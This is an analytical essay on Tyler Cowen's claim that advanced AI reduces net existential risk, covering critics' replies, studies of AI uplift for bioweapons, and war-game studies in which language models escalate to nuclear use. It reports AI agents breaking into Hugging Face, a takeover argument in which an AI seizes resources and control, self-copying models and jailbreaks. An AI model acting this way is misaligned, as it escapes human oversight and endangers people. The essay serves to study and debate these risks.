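# Tyler Cowen's argument that AI lowers other existential risks and that delay is therefore costly

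## What Cowen claims and how the argument runs

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who argues that advanced artificial intelligence is more likely to reduce than to increase the total risk of a catastrophe that ends human civilisation. He weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers it could reduce, whereas debates about slowing AI usually weigh its danger against its economic benefits. People already live with the threat of nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and AI could advance the science that might reduce those threats. If he is right, a policy that delays AI also leaves people exposed to the older threats for longer.

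Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and directs the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution, hosts a podcast, and writes a column for The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet. He previously wrote for Bloomberg.

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, for example through an irreversible collapse. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can rebuild. Advanced AI is AI that can do most scientific and intellectual work at least as well as people can, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Transition risk is the one-time chance that the arrival of advanced AI itself ends in existential catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly chance of an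 existential catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI, so it accumulates for as long as nobody reduces it. Net existential risk is the total from all causes, including AI. Delay means any policy that postpones advanced AI, from a pause of a few months to a ban lasting decades.

### Two short texts from 2023

Cowen (2023) states the idea in one sentence of *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023 and The Free Press reprinted that May. Most of the post is about history. He writes that nearly all Americans now alive have lived in a bubble, with American dominance abroad keeping them physically safe and no radical technological change. He argues that AI is bringing radical change back, while the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan are straining American dominance. Slowing AI would therefore not preserve the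 calm, in his view, because there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose.

Cowen himself raises the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground, because the old order is ending anyway. The open question is whether people "at least get something for our trouble". He thinks they do with AI, because intelligence becomes more freely available and American leadership lasts a little longer. The claim that matters here, that AI can help with other existential risks, appears between those two benefits in a single ten-word sentence without an example.

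The post's main analogy is the printing press. Cowen says it made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps the wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day could have forecast any of this, he argues, but anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right attitude to detailed predictions of AI doom. He also wonders whether a society too timid to face more intelligence might perish with or without AI, which is a looser version of the argument that standing still is dangerous too.

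Eight months later, while OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in the news, Cowen returned to the subject in a Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers, reprinted. It is his fullest statement of the argument, though only a newspaper column. He opens by assuring readers that AI is no more dangerous than the many other existential risks humanity faces. That alone is not very reassuring, since a new danger as large as nuclear war would add to the total risk. Several paragraphs later he makes a stronger claim, writing that he views AI "as more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks".

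Cowen makes his argument in four sentences. He says that humanity already faces numerous existential risks, that limiting them takes better science, that strong AI is one way to improve science, and that the default path without AI is "hardly comforting". He concedes that the older risks may not kill every human being, though they could deal civilisation a decisive blow. He also grants that AI may help terrorists make a bioweapon, but answers that the internet already made this a worry and that AI may help with cures. He accepts that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers aggregate risk, and without one he opts for "a world with more intelligence and science rather than less".

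Cowen gives no probabilities in either text for the danger from AI or from everything else, and he does not estimate how much AI would reduce those other dangers. This is partly deliberate, because he thinks asking people for their probability of doom is the wrong question. He thinks AI is not going to stop, so he would rather people reason at the margin about what to do now. His "obvious answer" is to work on making AI better, safer and more likely to lower risks. He objects to delay as a means to safety, but he supports safety research. In the March post he backs constructive work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and mentions that he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

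### The longer outlook

The AI argument grew out of views that Cowen held well before ChatGPT. In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that sustained economic growth should be a central aim of policy because its returns compound over generations. The whole case depends on a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long, a condition the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew out in a 2020 interview with Cowen, published as *The Great Reset*. If the horizon is too short, growth has no time to compound. If it is too long, the smallest chance of ending the world outweighs any gain in living standards, so you stop caring about growth and "just care about safety."

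Cowen keeps the time horizon short enough for his argument by being pessimistic about how long civilization will last. He recalled having once estimated, "semi-joking, but also semi-serious", that humanity had another 700 or 800 years left. He had made the estimate off the top of his head and hardly remembered it, but he recognised the figure because he had seen someone repeat it on Twitter. This is the closest he comes to a number for background risk, and it implies a little over one chance in a thousand each year if the risk is constant. The estimate is a guess about the end of "what we know is civilization", with no model behind it, so it is very weak evidence.

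He gave weapons of mass destruction as the reason. A major war is unlikely in any one year, but over a long enough period one will come. When Patel raised Steven Pinker's finding that violence has declined, Cowen replied that the same data fit a pattern in which major wars come less often but each is worse than the last. He asked what would happen once a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He expected the trigger to be a rogue general, an unhinged president or a false alarm about incoming missiles, and he thought a third world war was certain to happen eventually but "probably not soon".

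He also did not accept the usual answer to this pessimism, which is that humans will settle the galaxy and have an enormous future. On that view, nearly everything in the present matters little compared with getting there. Cowen doubts that humans will settle the galaxy, because of the speed of light and the difficulty of travel, and he distrusts the form of the argument. He likened it to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward overrides every ordinary consideration. Many people who put extinction risk above all else reason from a future of that size. Cowen thinks in terms of centuries on Earth, a scale on which losing a decade of progress matters.

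Patel suggested to Cowen that standing still might not be the cautious choice, because a civilisation may need growth to solve the problems it will inevitably face in the long run. "That's correct," said Cowen. His 2023 argument about AI is the same, with AI in place of growth.

### The argument in four premises

Cowen never sets the argument out step by step. Arranged so that the conclusion about delay follows, it runs:

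1. Background risk is substantial.
2. Advanced AI would lower it.
3. Transition risk is too small, or too hard to know, to outweigh that gain.
4. Delay gives up the gain without buying enough safety in return.

Cowen says explicitly that background risk is substantial, but he doesn't say how large it is, and his own concession makes it harder to estimate. A nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors who rebuilt would be a global catastrophe, but it counts as an existential risk only to the extent that recovery might fail. Cowen's Bloomberg column therefore widens the subject when it moves from "existential risks" to a decisive blow against "civilization as we know it". A defender of his argument can estimate the chance that a shattered civilisation never recovers, which will make background risk a good deal smaller than the chance of a terrible war. Or the defender can count global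 catastrophes as well, which is reasonable, since most people would give up a lot to avoid one. But then the defender has to say how many recoverable disasters are as bad as one extinction.

In 2020 Cowen thought the great war was probably not near. Delaying AI by five years means going without its protection for some five-year period, so the harm from delay depends on the danger in those years, not on the near-certainty of disaster over eight centuries.

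Cowen also claims in the text that advanced AI would lower background risk, because AI improves science and science limits risk. He doesn't state the further assumption that people will turn the extra science into protection faster than others turn it into weapons. The omission is surprising, because he had discussed this problem before. When Patel offered him the physicist David Deutsch's argument that free societies will out-innovate their enemies and so stay ahead of the means of destruction, Cowen said it was possibly true but countered that destroying costs far less than building. His $50,000 bomb is an example of technical progress *raising* background risk. In the March 2023 post, he used the same asymmetry to explain why people who sit and think about AI talk themselves into pessimism. The two uses are compatible, but anyone who accepts the first needs some reason to think that AI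 will help builders more than destroyers.

For the claim about transition risk, Cowen offers attitudes more than an estimate. He grants that the risk is not zero, but calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", as he does every other specific future, and says he is optimistic about alignment. In an interview with *The Point*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would "rise up and destroy the world". His argument needs a comparison of the danger with the gain, and none of these remarks provides one. His claim that AI is more likely to lower net risk than to raise it covers only the likelier direction, not how far risk would move. Someone who thought AI had a 70 per cent chance of lowering total risk by one percentage point and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by ten could agree with Cowen's claim and still expect AI to make the world more dangerous.

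Cowen leaves the premise about delay mostly unstated. He says that pressing "stop" or even "slow down" on the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake. His other remarks concern whether delay is possible and who would benefit from it: AI will not stop, international cooperation is not on offer, and waiting might hand the lead to China. Those are reasons to think a pause would fail. He does not spell out in either text the separate claim that a successful pause would lead to deaths by postponing defences against pathogens or war. That claim follows from the other three premises only if the extra time would do little to reduce transition risk. This depends on what alignment researchers could do with a few more years, which Cowen, who funds some of their work, does not discuss.

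### Cowen's position in 2026

In his more recent columns, Cowen puts the most emphasis on whether delay is feasible. In the summer of 2026, a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. His answer, he wrote in The Free Press, was "Not much." The AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness had just lost $35 billion in two weeks of July, and he accepted that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt. He argued that neither the loss nor such bankruptcies would matter greatly to the technology, because Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. If he is right, nobody can carry out a long delay, and the premise about delay matters mainly for short pauses and for rules that slow AI slightly.

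Cowen is on record as expecting AI of roughly the power that his second premise requires. In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released with the names of sixteen Nobel laureates. According to the summary in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026), the signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within a decade and could transform the economy on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution did. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to make sure society benefits. The statement is about jobs and living standards rather than extinction.

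Cowen has changed which dangers he emphasizes. In 2023 he counted longer American dominance among AI's benefits. In a March 2026 Free Press column, he argued that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI systems, which may become "the bad guy itself". He posted the column's ending on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race*. He meant the United States, and cited the Vietnam War as the least controversial proof that it is not always a force for good. He has not turned against faster AI development, and The Free Press warned in the summary line under the column's title that America's enemies will not slow down. He wants some enthusiasm for faster technology, careful military procurement, and some of the anti-war suspicion of the 1960s and 1970s, a mixture he admits is not entirely consistent.

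This danger is hard to fit into the four premises. If a government misuses an AI that does exactly what it is told, the AI is not misaligned, so any lasting ruin that results would count towards background risk, which AI is supposed to reduce. Cowen has not said how he would weigh this danger against the gains from better science.

The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. The demand goes back to the Bloomberg column, where Cowen wrote that the pessimists he asks have almost never adjusted their portfolios to match their beliefs.

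## Whether AI would make pandemics and nuclear war less likely

The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on Cowen's older dangers and several others in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. By his reckoning the largest danger outside AI is one that Cowen's list leaves out. Ord estimated the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
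|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Engineered pandemics (outbreaks of pathogens that people have made or modified) make up about 94 per cent of the total. If AI eliminated the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, existential risk over the century would fall by about one chance in 10,000. Spread evenly over the century, all the risks in the table add up to roughly one chance in 2,800 each year. That is about a quarter of the rate implied by Cowen's guess that civilisation has 700 or 800 years left.

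Ord revisited the figures in early 2024 and thought none had moved very far. He judged that climate risk had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. He found the evidence on pandemics mixed, since Covid had exposed weak public health institutions but had also shown that scientists could have several vaccines ready within a year.

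These are one philosopher's judgements, and other forecasters rank the hazards differently. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, took part. Both groups thought biological threats were less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critique of Ord's biological estimates, argues that he needs to justify even his figure of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, because such probabilities can be many orders of magnitude smaller. If the critics are right, there is less background risk for AI to remove. On Ord's estimates, Cowen's case depends almost entirely on engineered pandemics, which AI could also make more likely.

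### Pandemics

AI could help prevent or contain a pandemic in several ways. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of blood, sewage or airport air and compares it with known organisms. Software monitoring this data could flag an unfamiliar sequence growing from week to week before doctors noticed an outbreak. AI also speeds up the design of drugs and vaccines. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system began predicting them, and the company has since published predicted structures for 200 million. Firms that make DNA to order can check their customers and compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and AI could help them recognise disguised sequences.

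Much of this helps attackers too. *Biosecurity and AI risks and opportunities* points out that faster cycles of designing, building and testing would serve bioterrorism as well as medicine. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*. Detection and clean air are exceptions, because sewage monitors and air filters can't be used to do much harm.

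Biological attacks are rare partly because the work is hard, and the worry is that a chatbot could coach an amateur through the steps where amateurs usually fail. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that near-term AI may change this less than the headlines suggest. Some people are already looking for such help. According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models how to enhance pathogens or toxins.

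Researchers can test how much AI helps by giving novices harmless versions of the same tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

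The AI group was still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely but are consistent with a moderate one.

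AI clearly helped novices with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting experiments with viruses, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also cites work showing that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA.

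The laboratory trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help an attacker, but the newest evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the rival Kimi K3 did. The participants only wrote plans, the result was not statistically significant, and the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

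The best available estimates of the size of the danger are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent for 2028, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

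If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert in the survey expected a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules), and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove its protections.

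There is reason to discount the fivefold rise. Before the laboratory trial, a separate group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the others. They overestimated both groups and expected a gap that did not appear. The 2028 survey also covers only AI's harmful effects, leaving out what it might do for vaccines and detection. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would still fall far short of a global catastrophe, let alone an existential one.

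In a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, Cowen's first answer to the worry about bioweapons was that the internet had already created the danger. The experiments test that claim fairly directly, because the comparison groups had internet access. For novices working in a laboratory with 2025 models, AI added little that the researchers could detect, which supports Cowen's claim, but it added a lot on computer-based tasks. An existing danger is also no reason to accept a larger one, and his answer gives no estimate of how much AI would increase it.

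Cowen's hope for cures is better founded for ordinary epidemics than for the extreme ones that dominate Ord's table. The Covid vaccines were designed quickly in 2020, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the year, and millions of people died in the meantime. AI can shorten the design stage, but that doesn't add manufacturing capacity. An attacker needs only one pathogen to work, while defenders have to get a product to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Early detection and clean air would matter more against a pathogen that could threaten humanity's survival, because they can slow an outbreak before there is a cure.

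### Nuclear war

War has no technical remedy comparable to a vaccine, which works against a virus whatever people intend. Governments choose to keep nuclear weapons, and better physics does not remove their reasons for fighting. Of the triggers that Cowen named in 2020, only a false alarm is mainly a technical problem. The existential part of the risk may also be small. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000, partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, though he expects the arsenals to grow. Any reduction in the risk of nuclear war from AI would therefore mostly help prevent a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

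AI could still help in some ways. Better analysis of radar and satellite data might help distinguish a real launch from a sensor fault, giving a president grounds to wait. Software that searches satellite images for undeclared silos would make cheating on a treaty harder to hide, so governments would be more willing to sign one. Negotiators could also use AI to look for trades that both sides would accept. All of this assumes that governments want an agreement. New START could not be extended again past February 2026, and the chief obstacle to a successor was hostility between Washington and Moscow, which no monitoring system would remove.

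The same tools could make war more likely. Sensors good enough to find hidden silos may also find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to strike back, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to fire early. Faster analysis can also shorten the time leaders believe they have. The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* recommends giving leaders longer to decide and moving away from launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in which people keep control of AI at about 6 per cent, if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Its main examples are AI-aggravated nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The figure comes from dividing up crowd forecasts according to the authors' own guesses, so it is very uncertain, but it is larger than all the risks in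 Ord's table combined.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI may still shape the advice those humans receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, which circulated widely in early 2026, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, with a small chance that an accident would make a move more escalatory than the player intended. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

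Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded winning, and no humans played the same game for comparison. A much larger study suggests that the rate of nuclear use also depends heavily on the format. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, including GPT-5.2, which had crossed the tactical threshold in 64 per cent of its war games. Threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

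Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pressure that builds up over a game. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

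So the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how likely a real war is. The two studies do give good reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, because crises come with deadlines and the advice is unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The arms-control results are less clear. For two models, about 70 per cent of answers were refusals to cooperate, but when the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a small sample, 14 of 24 answers were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Neither study looked at AI in early warning or treaty verification, where Cowen's hope is most plausible. The evidence doesn't settle whether AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war.

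### Whether the danger comes before the protection

Cowen could reply that all this concerns weak systems and that his argument is about much stronger ones. But the weaker systems come first, and the essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this order is dangerous. It says that nobody today knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that AI would bring that knowledge sooner by speeding up science in general, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, a malicious scientist could have the means by 2036, and governments would have had a tenth of the time to prepare.

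According to the essay, AI would remove that danger only once it was powerful enough to stop anyone from misusing biology, which would require control over nearly everything. Gradual progress would therefore mean a long dangerous period. A sudden jump would shorten that period but leave less time to make sure the powerful AI was safe.

The essay treats the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant because the ability to make such a pathogen would rise from zero either way. This goes too far, since good enough detection and air filtration could keep the chance of extinction low even after people knew how to make one. One commenter also disputes that the ability starts at zero, guessing that a state with $100 million to spend could have made such a pathogen decades ago. The essay concedes that biological risk in an AI-accelerated 2036 might be no higher than in a 2126 reached without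 AI. It argues instead that AI would raise the danger per year and leave less time to prepare, and this argument is convincing. Cowen's column compares a world with AI to a world without it but doesn't address the transition between them.

The best reply is that people can build the defensive uses first. One commenter gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software security flaws, and argues that defenders with even a short lead over attackers can patch whatever it finds. Another suggests steering AI towards monitoring for outbreaks and for the materials an attacker would need. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also thinks there is still time to build layers of defence, although scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses.

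The comparison with software makes biological defense look easier than it is. A patch costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of machines in days, while a new vaccine has to pass trials and then be given to people. The forecasts of a return to near-normal risk also depended on the best models' weights staying private, but developers already release strong models for anyone to download. Still, the reply refutes any claim that the danger *must* come before the defenses, because the order depends partly on what governments and companies choose to build.

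The survey also partly weakens Cowen's argument. The experts most trusted a screening law and stricter company practice, and the air filters already exist. None of these defences needs advanced AI, so a government could start on all of them now, whether AI development speeds up or slows down.

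## How critics answer Cowen on the danger from AI itself

Cowen's argument holds only if the arrival of advanced AI is less dangerous than the threats it would remove. He gives reasons for calm rather than an estimate of the danger: nobody can predict what such a technology will do, AI is coming whatever anyone decides, and investors are not worried. Three writers replied to his March 2023 post soon after it appeared, and the dispute was continuing in autumn 2026.

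### What follows from not knowing

Cowen's "radical agnosticism" gives little weight to any specific scenario for AI, including those in which it kills everyone, because nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a sound version of the argument and did not find one.

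Perhaps Cowen means that things almost never wipe out humanity, so a forecaster should start near zero and move only for strong evidence. Alexander replies that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, few people would take comfort from the fact that no starship has ever killed anyone. It is also unclear which historical record applies to AI. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one and replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The species record is shaky, since some of those ancestors may have evolved into their successors, but Alexander uses it only to show that the choice of record determines the estimate.

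Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is one of many possible outcomes, so if there are a hundred, it has a 1 per cent chance. By that method, anyone could halve the danger from the starship by thinking up another hundred harmless reasons for its visit. Alexander also considers the rule that an unproven danger counts as zero. It reminds him of early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. The evidence was missing because nobody had yet studied the question.

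Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent and asked for Cowen's number. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 1 per cent, or the 5 to 10 per cent that a survey suggested was the median AI researcher's view. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give any statement a probability of 50 per cent, but the result depends on how the alternatives are divided, which is the problem he had just described. "AI kills everyone" gets one half if the only alternative is that it doesn't, but one third if that alternative is split into a flourishing future and a stagnant one, so ignorance alone doesn't produce a probability, high or low.

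Agnosticism applied evenly would move everyone towards a middling estimate of the risk, including people who are nearly sure that AI is safe. It would also count against Cowen's later claim that AI is more likely to lower total risk than to raise it, since that is a forecast about a radical technology. He could reply that he distrusts detailed predictions but accepts broad ones drawn from history. That is reasonable, but his critics could then make broad predictions too.

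Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology, and in 2023 he thought the direct risks of GPT-4 were acceptable. He worries about systems that think better and faster than people and that anyone can copy. He argues that somebody will give such systems ambitious goals, since people were already turning GPT models into agents that act on their own. Control over resources, and over anyone who might interfere, helps with almost any ambitious goal, so a system able to take control would tend to take it. Its aims would then shape the future, and most possible aims leave no room for human beings.

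This argument doesn't depend on knowing how the takeover would happen. Someone living early in the Industrial Revolution could have correctly predicted that countries with industry would dominate those without it, without knowing the details. Mowshowitz puts the probability of disaster below 99 per cent, but he expects it unless something goes unusually well.

Cowen and Mowshowitz start from opposite defaults. Cowen reasons from past inventions, which mostly worked out, so a catastrophe seems to him to require a long chain of unlikely events. Mowshowitz thinks survival requires such a chain, because he reasons from what usually happens when a more capable force has different aims. He has a good reason to distrust the record Cowen relies on, since no earlier invention could pursue aims of its own. But he supports his own default by asking readers to consider most possible minds, or most possible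 arrangements of matter, which is another way of counting possibilities. Developers train AI on human writing and correct it with human feedback, so its aims are not a random draw from everything a mind could want. Judging how reliable that training is requires evidence about real systems.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that Cowen's own record as a sceptic about prediction also counts against him. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts that human-level AI might come soon made his head hurt. AI then advanced faster than he expected, and he changed his mind. Aschenbrenner points out that many of the people who had predicted the progress correctly, including the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, were also saying that nobody knew how to control much stronger systems. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but not a decisive one,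 because they had years of data on how AI improves with scale and, in 2023, very little on how control fails.

### The unsafe plane and the race with China

Even a large risk might be worth taking if someone else would take it anyway. Cowen argued in March 2023 that Americans led in AI and that waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an agreement, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

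Mowshowitz first answered Cowen's comparison with an unsafe plane by saying that he would not board a plane with only a 90 per cent chance of landing safely, and that if told everybody would have to fly eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety. This is a good answer as long as there is time to improve the plane, but Cowen argues in his point about China that there may not be.

Mowshowitz conceded that there might be no way out of the race. Using numbers he did not endorse, he wrote that if AI built quickly in America had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and AI built in China had a 75 per cent chance, building first might be right. But he argued that whoever did so should admit to running a 50 per cent risk, rather than call the risk undefined and then treat it as close to zero. He also thought that declaring a deal impossible would make the race faster and less safe.

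His demand for candour exposes a gap in Cowen's case. If a Chinese AI would be worse than an American one, that bears on who should build it but doesn't show how dangerous either would be. In a November 2023 column, which the Bangkok Post also carried, Cowen described a hostile power developing AI first as "not quite existential". If so, avoiding that outcome justifies haste only when haste adds very little to the chance of extinction, which is the point in dispute. Cowen has also become more open to cooperation. After AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he wrote a column, which he excerpted on Marginal Revolution, calling for a national "and, indeed, international effort" against models going rogue.

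Aschenbrenner accepts the China argument more fully than Cowen does. He expects human-level AI to be the most powerful weapon anyone has built, because whoever has it could put the equivalent of 100 million first-rate researchers to work on a project such as a bioweapon. He therefore concludes that the United States must both beat China and be able to control what it builds. The early Cold War was full of false alarms that could have started a nuclear war, and no sensible government would deploy a weapon if its makers doubted they could control it.

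Aschenbrenner modelled his proposal on Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for vaccines. In 2020 people argued over how much to lock down, and the programme made that choice less painful. He wanted a similar effort for alignment, with billion-dollar projects, mostly privately funded, that would attract the best machine-learning researchers. He also wanted independent testers to examine each powerful model before release. If they found that a model could help build bioweapons, or could copy itself across the internet and survive there, the company would hold it back until it passed safety checks.

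He had little faith in the six-month pause some people demanded in 2023. He expected companies to spend it preparing a bigger training run, so it would delay AI by much less than six months. Alignment research was going badly, and he thought it needed better projects more than it needed time. He also feared that raising the alarm over models that were not yet dangerous would make later warnings less credible, and that a pause would use up what might be the only chance to slow down. He thought a pause could make sense later, after a frightening incident or clear test results, if there were enough good researchers by then to use it.

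Aschenbrenner, who called himself an optimist, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over 20 years. Even that figure is a problem for Cowen, because the hazards in Ord's table add up to about 0.7 per cent over 20 years and 3.6 per cent over a century. A 5 per cent danger from AI would outweigh them even if AI immediately removed them all. Cowen's guess that civilisation has 700 or 800 years left is more favourable to his case, since it implies a risk of about 12 or 13 per cent over a century, but it also covers collapses from which people could recover.

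### Betting on disaster

Cowen also wrote in the November 2023 column that the risk of doom "does not show up in market prices". He argued that share prices would probably fall and become volatile before an AI catastrophe, so anyone who expects one can place a bet now. One way is to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back more cheaply after a fall. Another is to buy a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price before a set date. If the fixed price is far below today's, the option is "out of the money", so it is cheap and pays off only in a crash.

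When the journalist Tom Chivers wrote that shorting would be pointless, Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that worriers could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their savings invested. He thinks most bad scenarios include a panic during which the puts would pay off "well before everyone dies". In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he asked worriers for a forecast of what AI break-ins will cost and a list of the assets they had shorted. He added that his own list would be empty because he expects the costs to be manageable.

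Yglesias answered in September 2026 that people who worry about AI think it will become transformative and that this has a real chance of killing everyone. He argued that the first belief is the one that matters to an investor, and it is a reason to buy. He had heard them advise buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buying options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. On this view, the investors who disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble. Aschenbrenner had made a similar point in 2023, when he said that many worried people he knew had bought Nvidia early.

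Cowen's put options pay only if the market crashes while there is still time to spend the money. They pay nothing if AI firms earn huge profits until humans lose control of AI, or if catastrophe comes without warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this decade, and a one in five chance that such a catastrophe would begin with a long market crash. That person would be paying for options for ten years with a 2 per cent chance of a payout. Whether that is sensible depends on the price of the options, and someone could be very worried about AI and still decline to buy them.

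Professional investors have their own reasons to ignore extinction. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, is far less worried about AI ending humanity than about security or operational failures that would cost companies money, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). A fund manager can respond to a failed software update, but no portfolio can protect investors against human extinction.

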